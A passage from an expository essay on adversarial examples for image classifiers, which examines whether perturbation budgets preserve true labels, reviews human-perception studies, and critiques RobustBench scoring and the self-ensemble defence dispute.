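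Nobody can compute ε*(x) exactly for a photograph, but the size of any label-changing perturbation is an upper limit. In ℓ2, ε*(x) is at most 19 for the goldfinch picture and at most 22 for a second picture, in which Tramèr and colleagues replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry.

The distance to a change of meaning varies because objects differ in size and contrast. If a bird covers four times as many pixels, repainting it with the same change per pixel doubles the ℓ2 norm of the change and quadruples the ℓ0 norm. The ℓ∞ norm stays the same because it measures only the largest change to any value. Contrast matters more for ℓ∞, since an attacker can make a grey bird disappear into a grey sky with small changes to each value. The distance also varies with handwriting, since a 4 with an almost closed top needs less ink to become a 9 than one with a wide opening.

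No single perturbation budget therefore suits a whole data set. If the budget is small enough for the image whose true label changes most easily, the other images get less protection than they could have. If it is larger, a robust model will misclassify some altered versions of that image, because it keeps the same prediction after the true label has changed.

Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each image, which would require either an automated method or human feedback on every one. Even with perfect thresholds, this would solve only half the problem. Tramèr and colleagues compare two altered versions of the same image. One is the nearest version with a new label, at distance ε*(x). The other is farther away but still has the original label, like a slightly shifted photograph. A budget below ε*(x) doesn't protect the model's answer on the second version. A budget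 large enough to include the second version also includes the first, and a model that keeps its answer there makes an invariance error. (They turned this argument into working attacks on robust digit classifiers.)

### Why an aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

A better measure of distance might avoid this conflict. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input with the same label as x is closer to x than every input with a different label:

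$$\text{if } O(x)=O(x_1)\neq O(x_2), \text{ then } \text{dist}(x,x_1)<\text{dist}(x,x_2)$$

They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof shows how to build each from the other.

With an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier would need only one correctly labelled example of each class, so ten images for MNIST, to classify every digit correctly. It would measure a new image's distance to each example and return the label of the nearest. If the new image is a 3, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the example 3 than to the other nine, however unusual its handwriting.

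Now suppose we have a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two inputs as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it gives them different labels. Every input in the same class as x is then closer to x than any input in another class, so the distance is aligned.

The lemma rules out an easy formula that captures the true label, unless the classification task itself has an easy solution. It also shows that testing a classifier with an aligned distance is circular, because anyone who had such a distance could use it as the classifier.

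But alignment is a very demanding condition, because it requires all members of a class to be closer to one another than to any outsider, including outsiders just across the boundary. In the example with numbers, the ordinary distance between two numbers is a sound measure, but it is not aligned, since 0.45 ("low") is closer to 0.55 ("high") than to 0.1 ("low"). With photographs, every picture of a goldfinch would have to be closer to every other goldfinch picture, whatever the pose or background, than to the same scene with a pineapple in place of the bird.

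A robustness test needs only a distance and a budget such that changes within the budget preserve the label. The budget need not cover every possible picture of a goldfinch. Even ℓ∞ meets this condition if the budget is tiny and the image is not already on the edge between two labels. The lemma also doesn't rule out a distance that perfectly predicts whether people find two pictures alike. Such a distance would fail the alignment condition anyway, because two goldfinch photographs can look very different.

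Some distances, though imperfect, are better than others at particular tasks. *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2022) tested whether several distances were smaller between an image and its shifted copy than between the image and a reference image. A pixel-by-pixel distance failed on every shifted image, while distances computed from a neural network's internal features without regard to position succeeded on all of them. These learned distances also have weaknesses, such as the possibility that an attacker can fool the network that computes them.

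Structural similarity, which Sharif and colleagues used to design their images, can be low when the meaning is unchanged and high when it has changed. The slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 out of 1, while two portraits showing different people's faces scored 0.95. Adding plain noise to one of the portraits lowered the score to 0.87, even though it still showed the same person.

Another option is to allow several kinds of change, such as either faint noise or a small rotation. This includes harmless changes that a norm bound alone would exclude. But Sharif and colleagues warn that if one of the permitted kinds can change the label, the combined set can too. For example, if the noise bound is already too large, adding rotations does not remove any of the perturbations that change the label.

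## Can small perturbations change what people see?

A perturbation can affect human viewers in three ways. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat to make a network answer "dog". People may notice the tampering. They may lean towards "dog" when they have to guess, for example when an experimenter asks which of two cat pictures looks more like a dog. Or they may call the picture a dog. The true label changes only in the third case, though all three could be described as "fooling people".

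People can notice perturbations well within the usual budgets. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) report that viewers almost always missed the smallest changes tested but detected larger ones, of at most 8/255, with some consistency. Someone who notices faint noise over a cat will still call it a cat, so separate experiments are needed to test whether perturbations change people's guesses or labels.

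### Flashed images

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations made to fool networks also mislead people. They built each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool a new one, and perhaps also a person. They placed a blurring step in front of each network to imitate the eye, which sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. The perturbations changed pixel values by 32/255, four times the common limit, and were visible on the screen.

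The 38 participants saw each image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered pictures, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with what the picture shows. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the unflipped perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89%.

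Participants also made more mistakes with the unflipped perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which presents the same data as its first experiment, reports a difference in error rate of between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Only 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs were less accurate with the unflipped perturbation.

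Elsayed and colleagues argue that the perturbations did not change the true labels, because people with no time limit generally still name the original class. In a later version of the cat-and-dog test with unlimited viewing time, the 50 participants chose the wrong animal for 13.5% of the perturbed images.

They also point out that if the true label is whatever viewers say when given unlimited time, a perturbation that changes the viewers' answer also changes the true label, so it hasn't fooled them. Showing that the viewers were wrong would require another source of truth, such as knowledge of the object in front of the camera.

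### Degraded vision or a push towards another class?

The extra errors might show only that the perturbation made the pictures harder to see. The control, which flips the perturbation upside down, partly answers this objection because it adds the same amount of noise. But a perturbation made for a particular picture may cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version covers other details.

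Veerabadran and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and the test with unlimited viewing gives it some support. In that test, the error rate was 13.5% with the unflipped perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. Since people could look for as long as they liked, brief viewing can't explain the difference, but hidden details could.

In another part of the 2018 experiment, Elsayed and colleagues showed participants pictures for which both available answers were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" or towards "cat", and have to choose between the two. In all three groups of classes, participants chose the class the perturbation was aimed at more than half the time. This is harder to explain as degraded vision, because damage to the picture of the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer one animal over the other, so the perturbation must have carried some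 information about the class it was aimed at. These perturbations were slightly larger, at 40/255, and the bias was statistically significant only when people answered quickly.

A forced guess is weak evidence of what someone sees, though. A patch of the right colour might be enough to tip a choice between two wrong answers. (Elsayed and colleagues guarded against one such cue by removing pictures with large green lawns, which almost always showed dogs.)

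Earlier disagreements about human responses to adversarial images involved the same problem. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate a network's labels for many kinds of image, including patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. A person can guess that a computer would call a patch of static a "peacock" without seeing a peacock in it.

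### Choosing between two images with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues removed both the time pressure and the large perturbations in their later experiments. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The pair stayed on the screen until they answered. Because both versions show the same thing, participants couldn't choose by identifying it, so even a slight influence from the perturbations could show in their choices. The perturbations were 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255.

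| Participants | The two images | What the participants chose | Bias above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **389** | A cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | The more cat-like image | 3 to 5 points |
| **396** | A picture of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation mirrored left to right | The more cat-like image | 5 to 7 points |
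| **389** | One picture perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture perturbed towards "truck" | The more cat-like image in some blocks, the more truck-like in others | 5 to 7 points |

The cat stands for several classes that the experiments used, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

The comparison of more and less cat-like cats might only show that sharpening a picture of a cat could make it look more like a cat. In the mirrored comparison, the unmirrored perturbation distorted the picture more visibly, and participants might have picked the distorted image, although a separate control suggested that they did not. The cat-and-truck comparison avoids both problems because people chose differently from the same pair depending on which question they heard, which blur or distortion alone would not cause. Its drawback is that the task is odd, such as deciding which of two omelettes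 looks more like a cat.

The bias is real but small. In the cat-and-truck design with the smallest perturbations, people chose the image that matched the question 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determines some choices and the rest are coin flips, it determines 4% of the human choices and about 71% of the network's. An effect as small as the human one is detectable only because hundreds of people each made 96 choices.

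Participants also made relatively few errors when classifying single images, even at 16/255, so the effect didn't change the correct label. If one version of an omelette photo looks slightly more cat-like than another, it still shows an omelette, and a network that classifies it as a cat is wrong.

### Perturbations that change the answer

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects. They made perturbed photographs by attacking an ordinary ResNet50 and ResNet50s adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, then showed the photographs to people.

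The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then had unlimited time to pick one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The researchers also estimated how often each participant answered without regard to the picture, and corrected the results for this.

In one experiment, the attack only had to move the model's answer away from the original category. When perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 30 were made on the model trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of human answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations of the same size made on the ordinary model had little effect on people's answers.

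The 90% figure alone doesn't prove that the pictures changed meaning. A person who recognised nothing and guessed at random among nine categories would also miss the original one about 89% of the time. The pictures could therefore have lost their original label without gaining another.

In a second experiment, the attack targeted one chosen category, and people picked that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. People guessing at an unreadable picture couldn't reach that rate. When Gaziv and colleagues instead blended the photograph with a real picture from the target category, within the same perturbation budget, people chose that category no more often than at baseline. The attack worked about as well from other starting points, succeeding 55% of the time on arbitrary photographs from the internet and 70% on random noise.

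We can't tell from the average how many pictures got a new true label. A 60% rate could mean that nearly everyone gave the new answer for 60% of the pictures, or that 60% of viewers gave it for every picture. Under the rule that a label changes only when more than 70% of raters agree on a new one, many labels would change in the first case and none in the second. Some images had answers from only two people, so the experiment is better for estimating the average than for deciding whether each picture's label changed.

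### How small is a budget of 30?

The images were 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 size of 30 changes each value by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.077\approx\frac{19.7}{255}$$

This is nearly two and a half times the common budget of 8/255, which allows an ℓ2 size of at most about 12.2 on images of this size. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 size of 19.

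A perturbation of size 30 is small by other measures. Gaziv and colleagues give the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs as about 130, and they estimate that people can still recognize pictures with random noise up to a size of 30. The experiment therefore shows that a budget can be small enough for people to withstand random noise, yet large enough to include many pictures they would label differently. It did not test whether this is also true of the common budget of 8/255.

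There is more direct, though looser, evidence at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines attacks on a classifier that combines views of a picture at several resolutions. Among the attacks that fooled the classifier within this budget, the note calls changes in what people saw "not infrequent". People overwhelmingly labelled one altered picture of a house as a road, and consistently labelled an altered picture of the sea as a mountain. The classifier gave the same answers as the people, but was marked wrong on both pictures because it was scored against the original labels. These examples come only from successful attacks, so they don't give a rate for all pictures (human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images bears on that more directly).

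### Why the model behind the perturbation matters

Gaziv and colleagues used the same starting photographs and the same limits on perturbation size for every model, so the difference in people's answers must come from how each attack changed the photographs within those limits. An attack doesn't have to change the features people use unless the model uses them too, as with the four-pixel classifier that went by the line's direction instead of its brightness.

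Adversarial training makes a network more like that classifier. It penalises reliance on any pattern that a small perturbation can reverse, so the network has to depend more on patterns that take a larger perturbation to fake, such as large shapes and strong edges. People depend on many of these too. Redgrave and Czajka credit Tsipras and colleagues (2019) with the related observation that adversarial training makes maps of the pixels behind a network's answer easier for people to interpret.

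Perturbations made on the model trained at a budget of 3 affected people more than those made on the model trained at 1, but raising the budget to 10 did not clearly improve how closely people and models agreed, and the perturbations disrupted people's answers less relative to their size. Models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations were much worse at steering people towards a chosen category than those trained against ℓ2.

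The design of the network used to make a perturbation also affects how much it influences people. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations made on convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbourhoods, with ones made on self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. They asked 396 people which of two images looked more like the target class, and people chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preference for them rose slightly with the difference in edge strength.

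Even if people keep giving the original label to images attacked through an ordinary network, the perturbation budget may still contain label-changing perturbations that such attacks aren't designed to find. Tests with random noise have the same limitation. A more demanding test would attack several kinds of model, including adversarially trained ones, and show people the resulting images.

### Human features inside ordinary perturbations

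Even perturbations made on ordinary networks contain traces that people can recognise, although other noise usually hides them. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) recovered these traces by averaging. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they made perturbations for ten slightly noisy copies on each of 270 networks, then averaged all 2,700 perturbations. Averaging tends to cancel out whatever is specific to one network, leaving what the networks share.

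They then showed people only the averaged perturbation, amplified to make it visible, and asked which of 20 classes it came from. Twelve people judged each quarter of the set. After the researchers dropped the best and worst score in each group, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. Many perturbations looked like a negative of the original object, such as the outline of a shark. Adding such a negative to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the shark.

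The recognisable part also causes much of the drop in the networks' accuracy. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original pictures correctly. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the averaged perturbation that fell on the object, accuracy dropped to between 32% and 37%. The part that fell on the background lowered it only to between 61% and 69%, even though it covered a larger area.

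But participants saw only the perturbation, never the perturbed photograph, so recognising a shark in it doesn't mean that the photograph has stopped showing a shark. In attacks aimed at a particular class, the averaged perturbations did add features of the new class, such as a larger and redder comb that made a hen look more like a cock. This worked best between similar animals. For a change such as car to snake, perturbations made for different networks alter the picture in different ways, and their features tend to cancel out when averaged.

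### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric account of why attacks on ordinary networks seldom need to draw anything recognisable. They consider all the inputs to which a network gives a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and adjust it until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary:

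$$\text{effective dimension} = \frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\dots+\lambda_D^2}$$

Here D is the number of values in an image and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten of these directions and not at all in the others, the effective dimension is 10.

The set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class had a dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, the dimension was about 10. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network accepts exponentially more images as cats than people would, a mismatch they call exponential misalignment. If the images a network calls "cat" fill nearly the whole space, some of them lie close to any photograph of a dog, and an attacker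 can reach one without adding anything that looks like a cat.

Across 18 networks, the effective dimension fell as nominal robust accuracy rose. But it was still about 250 in even the most robust networks, and most of the samples still looked like noise. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only for the classes with the lowest dimensions in the more robust networks. This fits the results of Gaziv and colleagues, because an attack on a robust network can reach fewer meaningless images.

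The size of the mismatch is less certain than its existence. The human figure comes from photographs, and nobody asked people which other images they would accept. It therefore leaves out the sketches, cartoons and recoloured pictures in which people also recognise cats. The sampling method may also inflate the figure for ordinary networks. It starts from random noise images, which already vary in almost every direction, and an ordinary network becomes confident after only a slight change to them, so the samples keep most of that variety. The finding that the network confidently labels noise as a cat still stands, but the correlation with robustness is less surprising if both numbers partly reflect how much an image has to change before the network's answer does.

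### How closely do robust models match people?

If robust models and people changed their answers at the same points, researchers could use a robust model in place of a human panel. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between those two classes with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture.

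Each classifier matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices on the pictures made to have it disagree with another model. The majority answer of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of those choices. The classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because when two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with the participant. The results still show that none of the four classifiers was much closer to people than the others, and that people largely agreed on pictures where the models disagreed.

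Seventeen other robust classifiers give a fairer measure because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen to be difficult for robust models, so agreement on ordinary photographs may well be higher.

Gaziv and colleagues also found that people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the best-matched model did before their answers changed to the same extent. At sizes in between, the model may already answer "dog" while most people still see a cat. A robust model can therefore help find perturbations that might change the label, but people have to judge whether they do.

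## How often do standard benchmark attacks change the true label?

Researchers usually compare robust image classifiers by running the same attacks on each one and counting how many attacked images it still gives the original label. They normally don't look at the images themselves. In 2024, one team examined the attacked images that had fooled its own record-setting CIFAR-10 model and judged that 28% no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class.

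### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual set of attacks is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It combines four methods. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step sizes automatically and try to raise different losses. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use the model's internals. It makes random changes and keeps the ones that bring the model closer to a mistake. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gives the original label against all four attacks.

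*RobustBench* is a public ranking based on these scores. AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of some kinds of model, so Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) restrict which models the ranking includes and invite other researchers to submit attacks tailored to a particular model. If a tailored attack fools a model more often than AutoAttack does, the ranking uses the lower score. For example, MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but a tailored attack cut this to 73.10% and left it in second place.

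The leading model in April 2026 had a nominal robust accuracy of 73.71% at the common budget of ℓ∞ = 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it on 300 million synthetic images as well as the real ones, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Progress has been slow, since the best score in RobustBench's 2020 table was already 65.87%. An ordinary network scores zero, though it classifies about 95% of unattacked images correctly.

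### Why the scores might level off

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They carried out 238 training runs with networks of different sizes and synthetic data sets of different sizes and quality, then fitted formulas to the results. With synthetic images as good as real ones, one of these formulas reduces to

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

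where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a loss of E corresponds to a nominal robust accuracy of about 90%. They also estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024.

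The limit could be below 100% simply because the formula extrapolates badly to infinitely large networks, since the largest network it was based on had 316 million weights. It could also be below 100% because attacks turn some images into pictures that nobody could label correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this second explanation by looking at the images that had fooled their best model.

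### Three people and GPT-4

The model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team sorted the attacked versions into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, did the same. The three people then labelled the unattacked versions.

On average, people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and it dropped by at least 21% for each person. GPT-4 named the original class for 44% of the attacked images. Elsayed and colleagues' participants, by contrast, mostly named the original class when they had enough time. The results probably differ because Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a robust model. Gaziv and colleagues had found that attacking robust models produces perturbations that affect people much more.

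Raters sometimes guess correctly, so a right answer doesn't prove that the class is still visible. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

They describe 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, as deceptive, meaning that the model and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer. In one example, a picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the human raters. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no object clearly. In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, a deceptive image has a new label, while an ambiguous one belongs in the garbage class. The attack therefore removed or replaced the label of 7.3% of the test images, including about 2.8% that received a new label.

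Even the 2.8% figure depends on how many people have to agree. A majority of two out of three falls just short of the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues require, so only unanimous cases would count under their rule.

### What the human accuracy figure measures

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of all the attacked images. This assumes that people would get every one of the 7,371 images that the model got right. Their published averages for all images and for valid images imply the following breakdown:

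| Attacked images | Number | Correct answers from an average person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 7,371 | 7,371 (assumed) | 100% |
| **Model wrong, image valid** | 1,902 | About 1,574 | 83% |
| **Model wrong, image invalid** | 727 | About 101 | 14% |
| **All** | 10,000 | 9,046 | 90.46% |

Bartoldson and colleagues counted 7.3% of the attacked images as invalid. They also say that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked images, but that figure is the human error rate. An average person made about 954 errors, or 9.5% of the test set, and about 328 of those were on images that the study counted as valid.

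The attack also didn't cause all of the human errors. People averaged about 64% on the attacked versions of the 2,629 images, a drop of 25%, so their accuracy on the originals was between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. They would have made about 300 to 400 errors without any attack, so the attack accounts for roughly 6 of the 9.5 points. This fits Zhang and Evans's finding that robust models tend to fail on images that people already disagree about.

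The model classified 93.68% of the unattacked test images correctly, so 632 of its 2,629 failures were on images it misclassified even without an attack. Some of the 727 invalid images may likewise have been hard for people to recognise before the attack. The validity rule does not exclude these, because it considers only how the raters labelled the attacked version. A fairer count would include only images that people recognised in the original but not in the attacked version, and the study collected the answers needed for this.

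Other features of the rule make the count of invalid images too low. GPT-4's vote can turn an invalid image into a valid one, but never the reverse. If an attack leaves a picture looking equally like a cat and a dog, four raters choosing between the two at random have a 69% chance of giving at least two correct answers, which is enough for the picture to pass as valid.

The raters are a more serious weakness. There were only three, all on the team trying to explain the plateau, and they knew the images had been attacked. Someone who sees a faint dog in one might answer "dog", or might suspect a trick and answer "cat". Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three people are too few, and put some of the images in an online quiz so others could check the results.

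Their estimate for people is close to the plateau of about 90% that their formulas predict, and they take this as support for both the estimate and the formulas. I think this agreement is weak evidence, because people automatically get credit for every image the model gets right, so their estimated accuracy can't be lower than the model's. If a future model scored 90%, the same method would put people at 90% or above, whatever they saw in the remaining images.

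Human accuracy doesn't limit a model's benchmark score either, because RobustBench compares the model's answer with the original label. A model can outscore people by answering "horse" for a picture that was originally labeled "horse" but that everyone now sees as a dog. The images from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that a model with a perfect score would be wrong about some of them. They support this conclusion better than the one the paper draws, that perfect robustness is impossible.

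### Removing the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This raises their model's score from 73.71% to

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000-727}=\frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273}\approx 79.49\%$$

By the same method, the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

But an invalid image shows only that one successful attack failed to preserve the label. The budget allows a huge number of other perturbations, some of which might fool the model while leaving the horse perfectly clear. The model's score should therefore be between 73.71%, if a label-preserving perturbation that fools it exists for all 727 images, and 80.98% (8,098 out of 10,000), if none exists for any of them. The revised score of 79.49% is near the top of this range, although nobody searched for such perturbations.

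Bartoldson and colleagues also call for attacks that produce only valid images, which would address this problem directly. Such an attack would need a way to detect invalid images and would have to keep searching after producing one.

Removing images also makes scores harder to compare, because AutoAttack computes new perturbations for each model. An image that becomes unreadable in an attack on one model may stay clear in an attack on another. The models would then be scored on different test sets.

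The correction probably varies by model too. Attacks on ordinary networks seldom change what people see, so benchmark scores probably understate the most robust models by more than the weaker ones. The invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, while only 6.4 points separate first place from tenth on RobustBench. The order may still be right, because the correction might be similar for all ten models. But third and fourth place are only half a point apart, and a small difference in their number of invalid images could reverse them.

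All these figures count the model as correct on the 7,371 images where it kept the original label. Nobody checked these images for invariance errors, where the human label changes but the model's answer doesn't. The benchmark counts such errors as successes. Labelling the images that AutoAttack tried and discarded would find some of them, but AutoAttack isn't a good way to find them because it searches for images that change the model's answer.

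If even 3% of the 7,371 images were ones that people would get wrong, the human estimate would fall from 90.46% to about 88.3%.

Invalid images may also affect the training of robust models. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in adversarial training can produce such images too.

### The dispute over the self-ensemble defence

A defence is hard to judge when the attack may have changed the label, as a dispute in 2024 and 2025 shows. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier called a multi-resolution self-ensemble. It feeds noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions into a network and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. Attacks on this classifier tended to produce patterns that resembled the target class, which suggested that it used some of the same features as people.

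Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024) that the defence was not robust. They attributed its apparent strength to gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are a poor guide to successful perturbations, so attacks that rely on them fail even though such perturbations exist. Their tailored attack reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero.

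However, an error in their code let the attack exceed its limit of 8/255 from the original picture. Each of up to 20 rounds started from the previous round's output and allowed another 8/255, so the total perturbation could reach 160/255. Fort documented the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, published in January 2025. When he reproduced the attack, the perturbation reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four.

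At 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The near-zero accuracy was therefore little evidence about the defence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error in December 2024, before Fort's note appeared.

They then corrected the attack and published a new version of their paper, in which their conclusion still held but the numbers were less extreme. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The 48% would have been a record, since the best model in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table scores 42.66%.

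Fort reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own correctly bounded attack. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 14%, because he tested a stronger version of the defence than Zhang and colleagues, who had attacked a version based on a public demonstration. Their corrected figures also come from only 100 test images, so their margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

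Fort also argued that some successful attacks had changed what the pictures showed. His evidence was that people had labelled the house a road and the sea a mountain. They were the audience at his November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, and they chose from a short list of possible classes.

Two pictures are enough to show that a perturbation within 8/255 can change people's answers, but they are almost no evidence of how often this happens. If only a quarter of successful attacks changed people's answers, two picked at random would both do so one time in 16. Fort chose these two as examples, so they are even weaker evidence than a random pair. People might also have answered "house" or "I can't tell" if the short list of classes had allowed it.

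The claimed 62% on CIFAR-10 would hold only if label changes explained nearly all of the 51-point drop to 11%. The attack would have to change the true label of about half of the test images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues found 7.3% of images invalid in their study. The two studies attacked different models, so the share could be higher for the self-ensemble, but a sevenfold difference would need much better evidence than two slides. The test set was small enough for a panel to settle the question by labelling every successfully attacked image.

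### How often people notice a change of 8/255

Redgrave and Czajka tested how often people notice perturbations of different sizes, using 330 participants recruited online. Each person saw five versions of each of ten bird photographs, one unaltered and the others with ℓ∞ perturbations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. For each picture, participants said whether someone had perturbed it.

Participants correctly identified more than 80% of the pictures perturbed at 8/255 and a majority of those perturbed at 4/255. They almost always missed the smallest perturbations, so they can't have done this by answering "perturbed" every time, which would have been right for four in five of the pictures.

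These conditions made detection easier than it would be in everyday use. Participants knew what to look for because the researchers had shown them examples before the test. They could also compare several versions of the same photograph, although nobody told them which one was the original.

The study measured whether people noticed the perturbation, not whether they still recognised the bird, so its detection rate of over 80% isn't comparable to the 7.3% rate of invalid CIFAR-10 images. Its pictures were also much larger, at 224 × 224 pixels instead of 32 × 32. Still, the results show that 8/255 is a poor definition of "imperceptible" for people who are looking for a perturbation.

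### Other attacks and ImageNet

Some attacks appear to leave the true label unchanged. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested geometric masks on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The researchers chose a mask setting that had been especially effective against some of their models. Six people then labelled 25 masked pictures at each difficulty level, and their average accuracy was above 93% at every level.

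Any laboratory could easily repeat this check, and it gives good reason to treat most of the models' errors on those pictures as real errors. The sample is too small to detect rare label changes, since if the mask changed the label of one picture in 100, a sample of 25 would contain no such picture about 78% of the time. The result applies only to this kind of mask, not to perturbations computed against a robust model.

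The human studies from 2026 don't measure how often AutoAttack changes the true label of an image in the full ImageNet benchmark. Guo compared human relabellings of unattacked photographs, and Reznik and colleagues collected human judgements on generated pictures that robust models disagreed about.

Reznik and colleagues tested additional robust classifiers at ℓ∞ = 4/255. AutoAttack lowered one classifier's accuracy from 75.3% to 38.8% and another's from 75.0% to 53.6%. Some of these drops, 36.5 and 21.4 percentage points, could come from attacks that changed the true label.

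The smaller budget should make label changes less common than at 8/255, but ImageNet has many similar classes, such as closely related dog breeds, and a small change may move a picture from one to another. The original labels are also less reliable than those of CIFAR-10, so if a rater disagrees with the label of an attacked photograph, the attack may have changed the correct label, or the original label may already have been wrong. An ImageNet study would therefore need people to label each photograph before and after the attack, preferably with different people seeing each version.

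## How can a provably robust model still be wrong?

Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier with a proof that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could change its answer from the original label. One of the researchers then edited 50 test digits by hand within that limit, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images. The proof is correct, but the edits had turned most of the digits into other digits, and the classifier kept its old answers, as the proof guarantees.

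### Invariance errors

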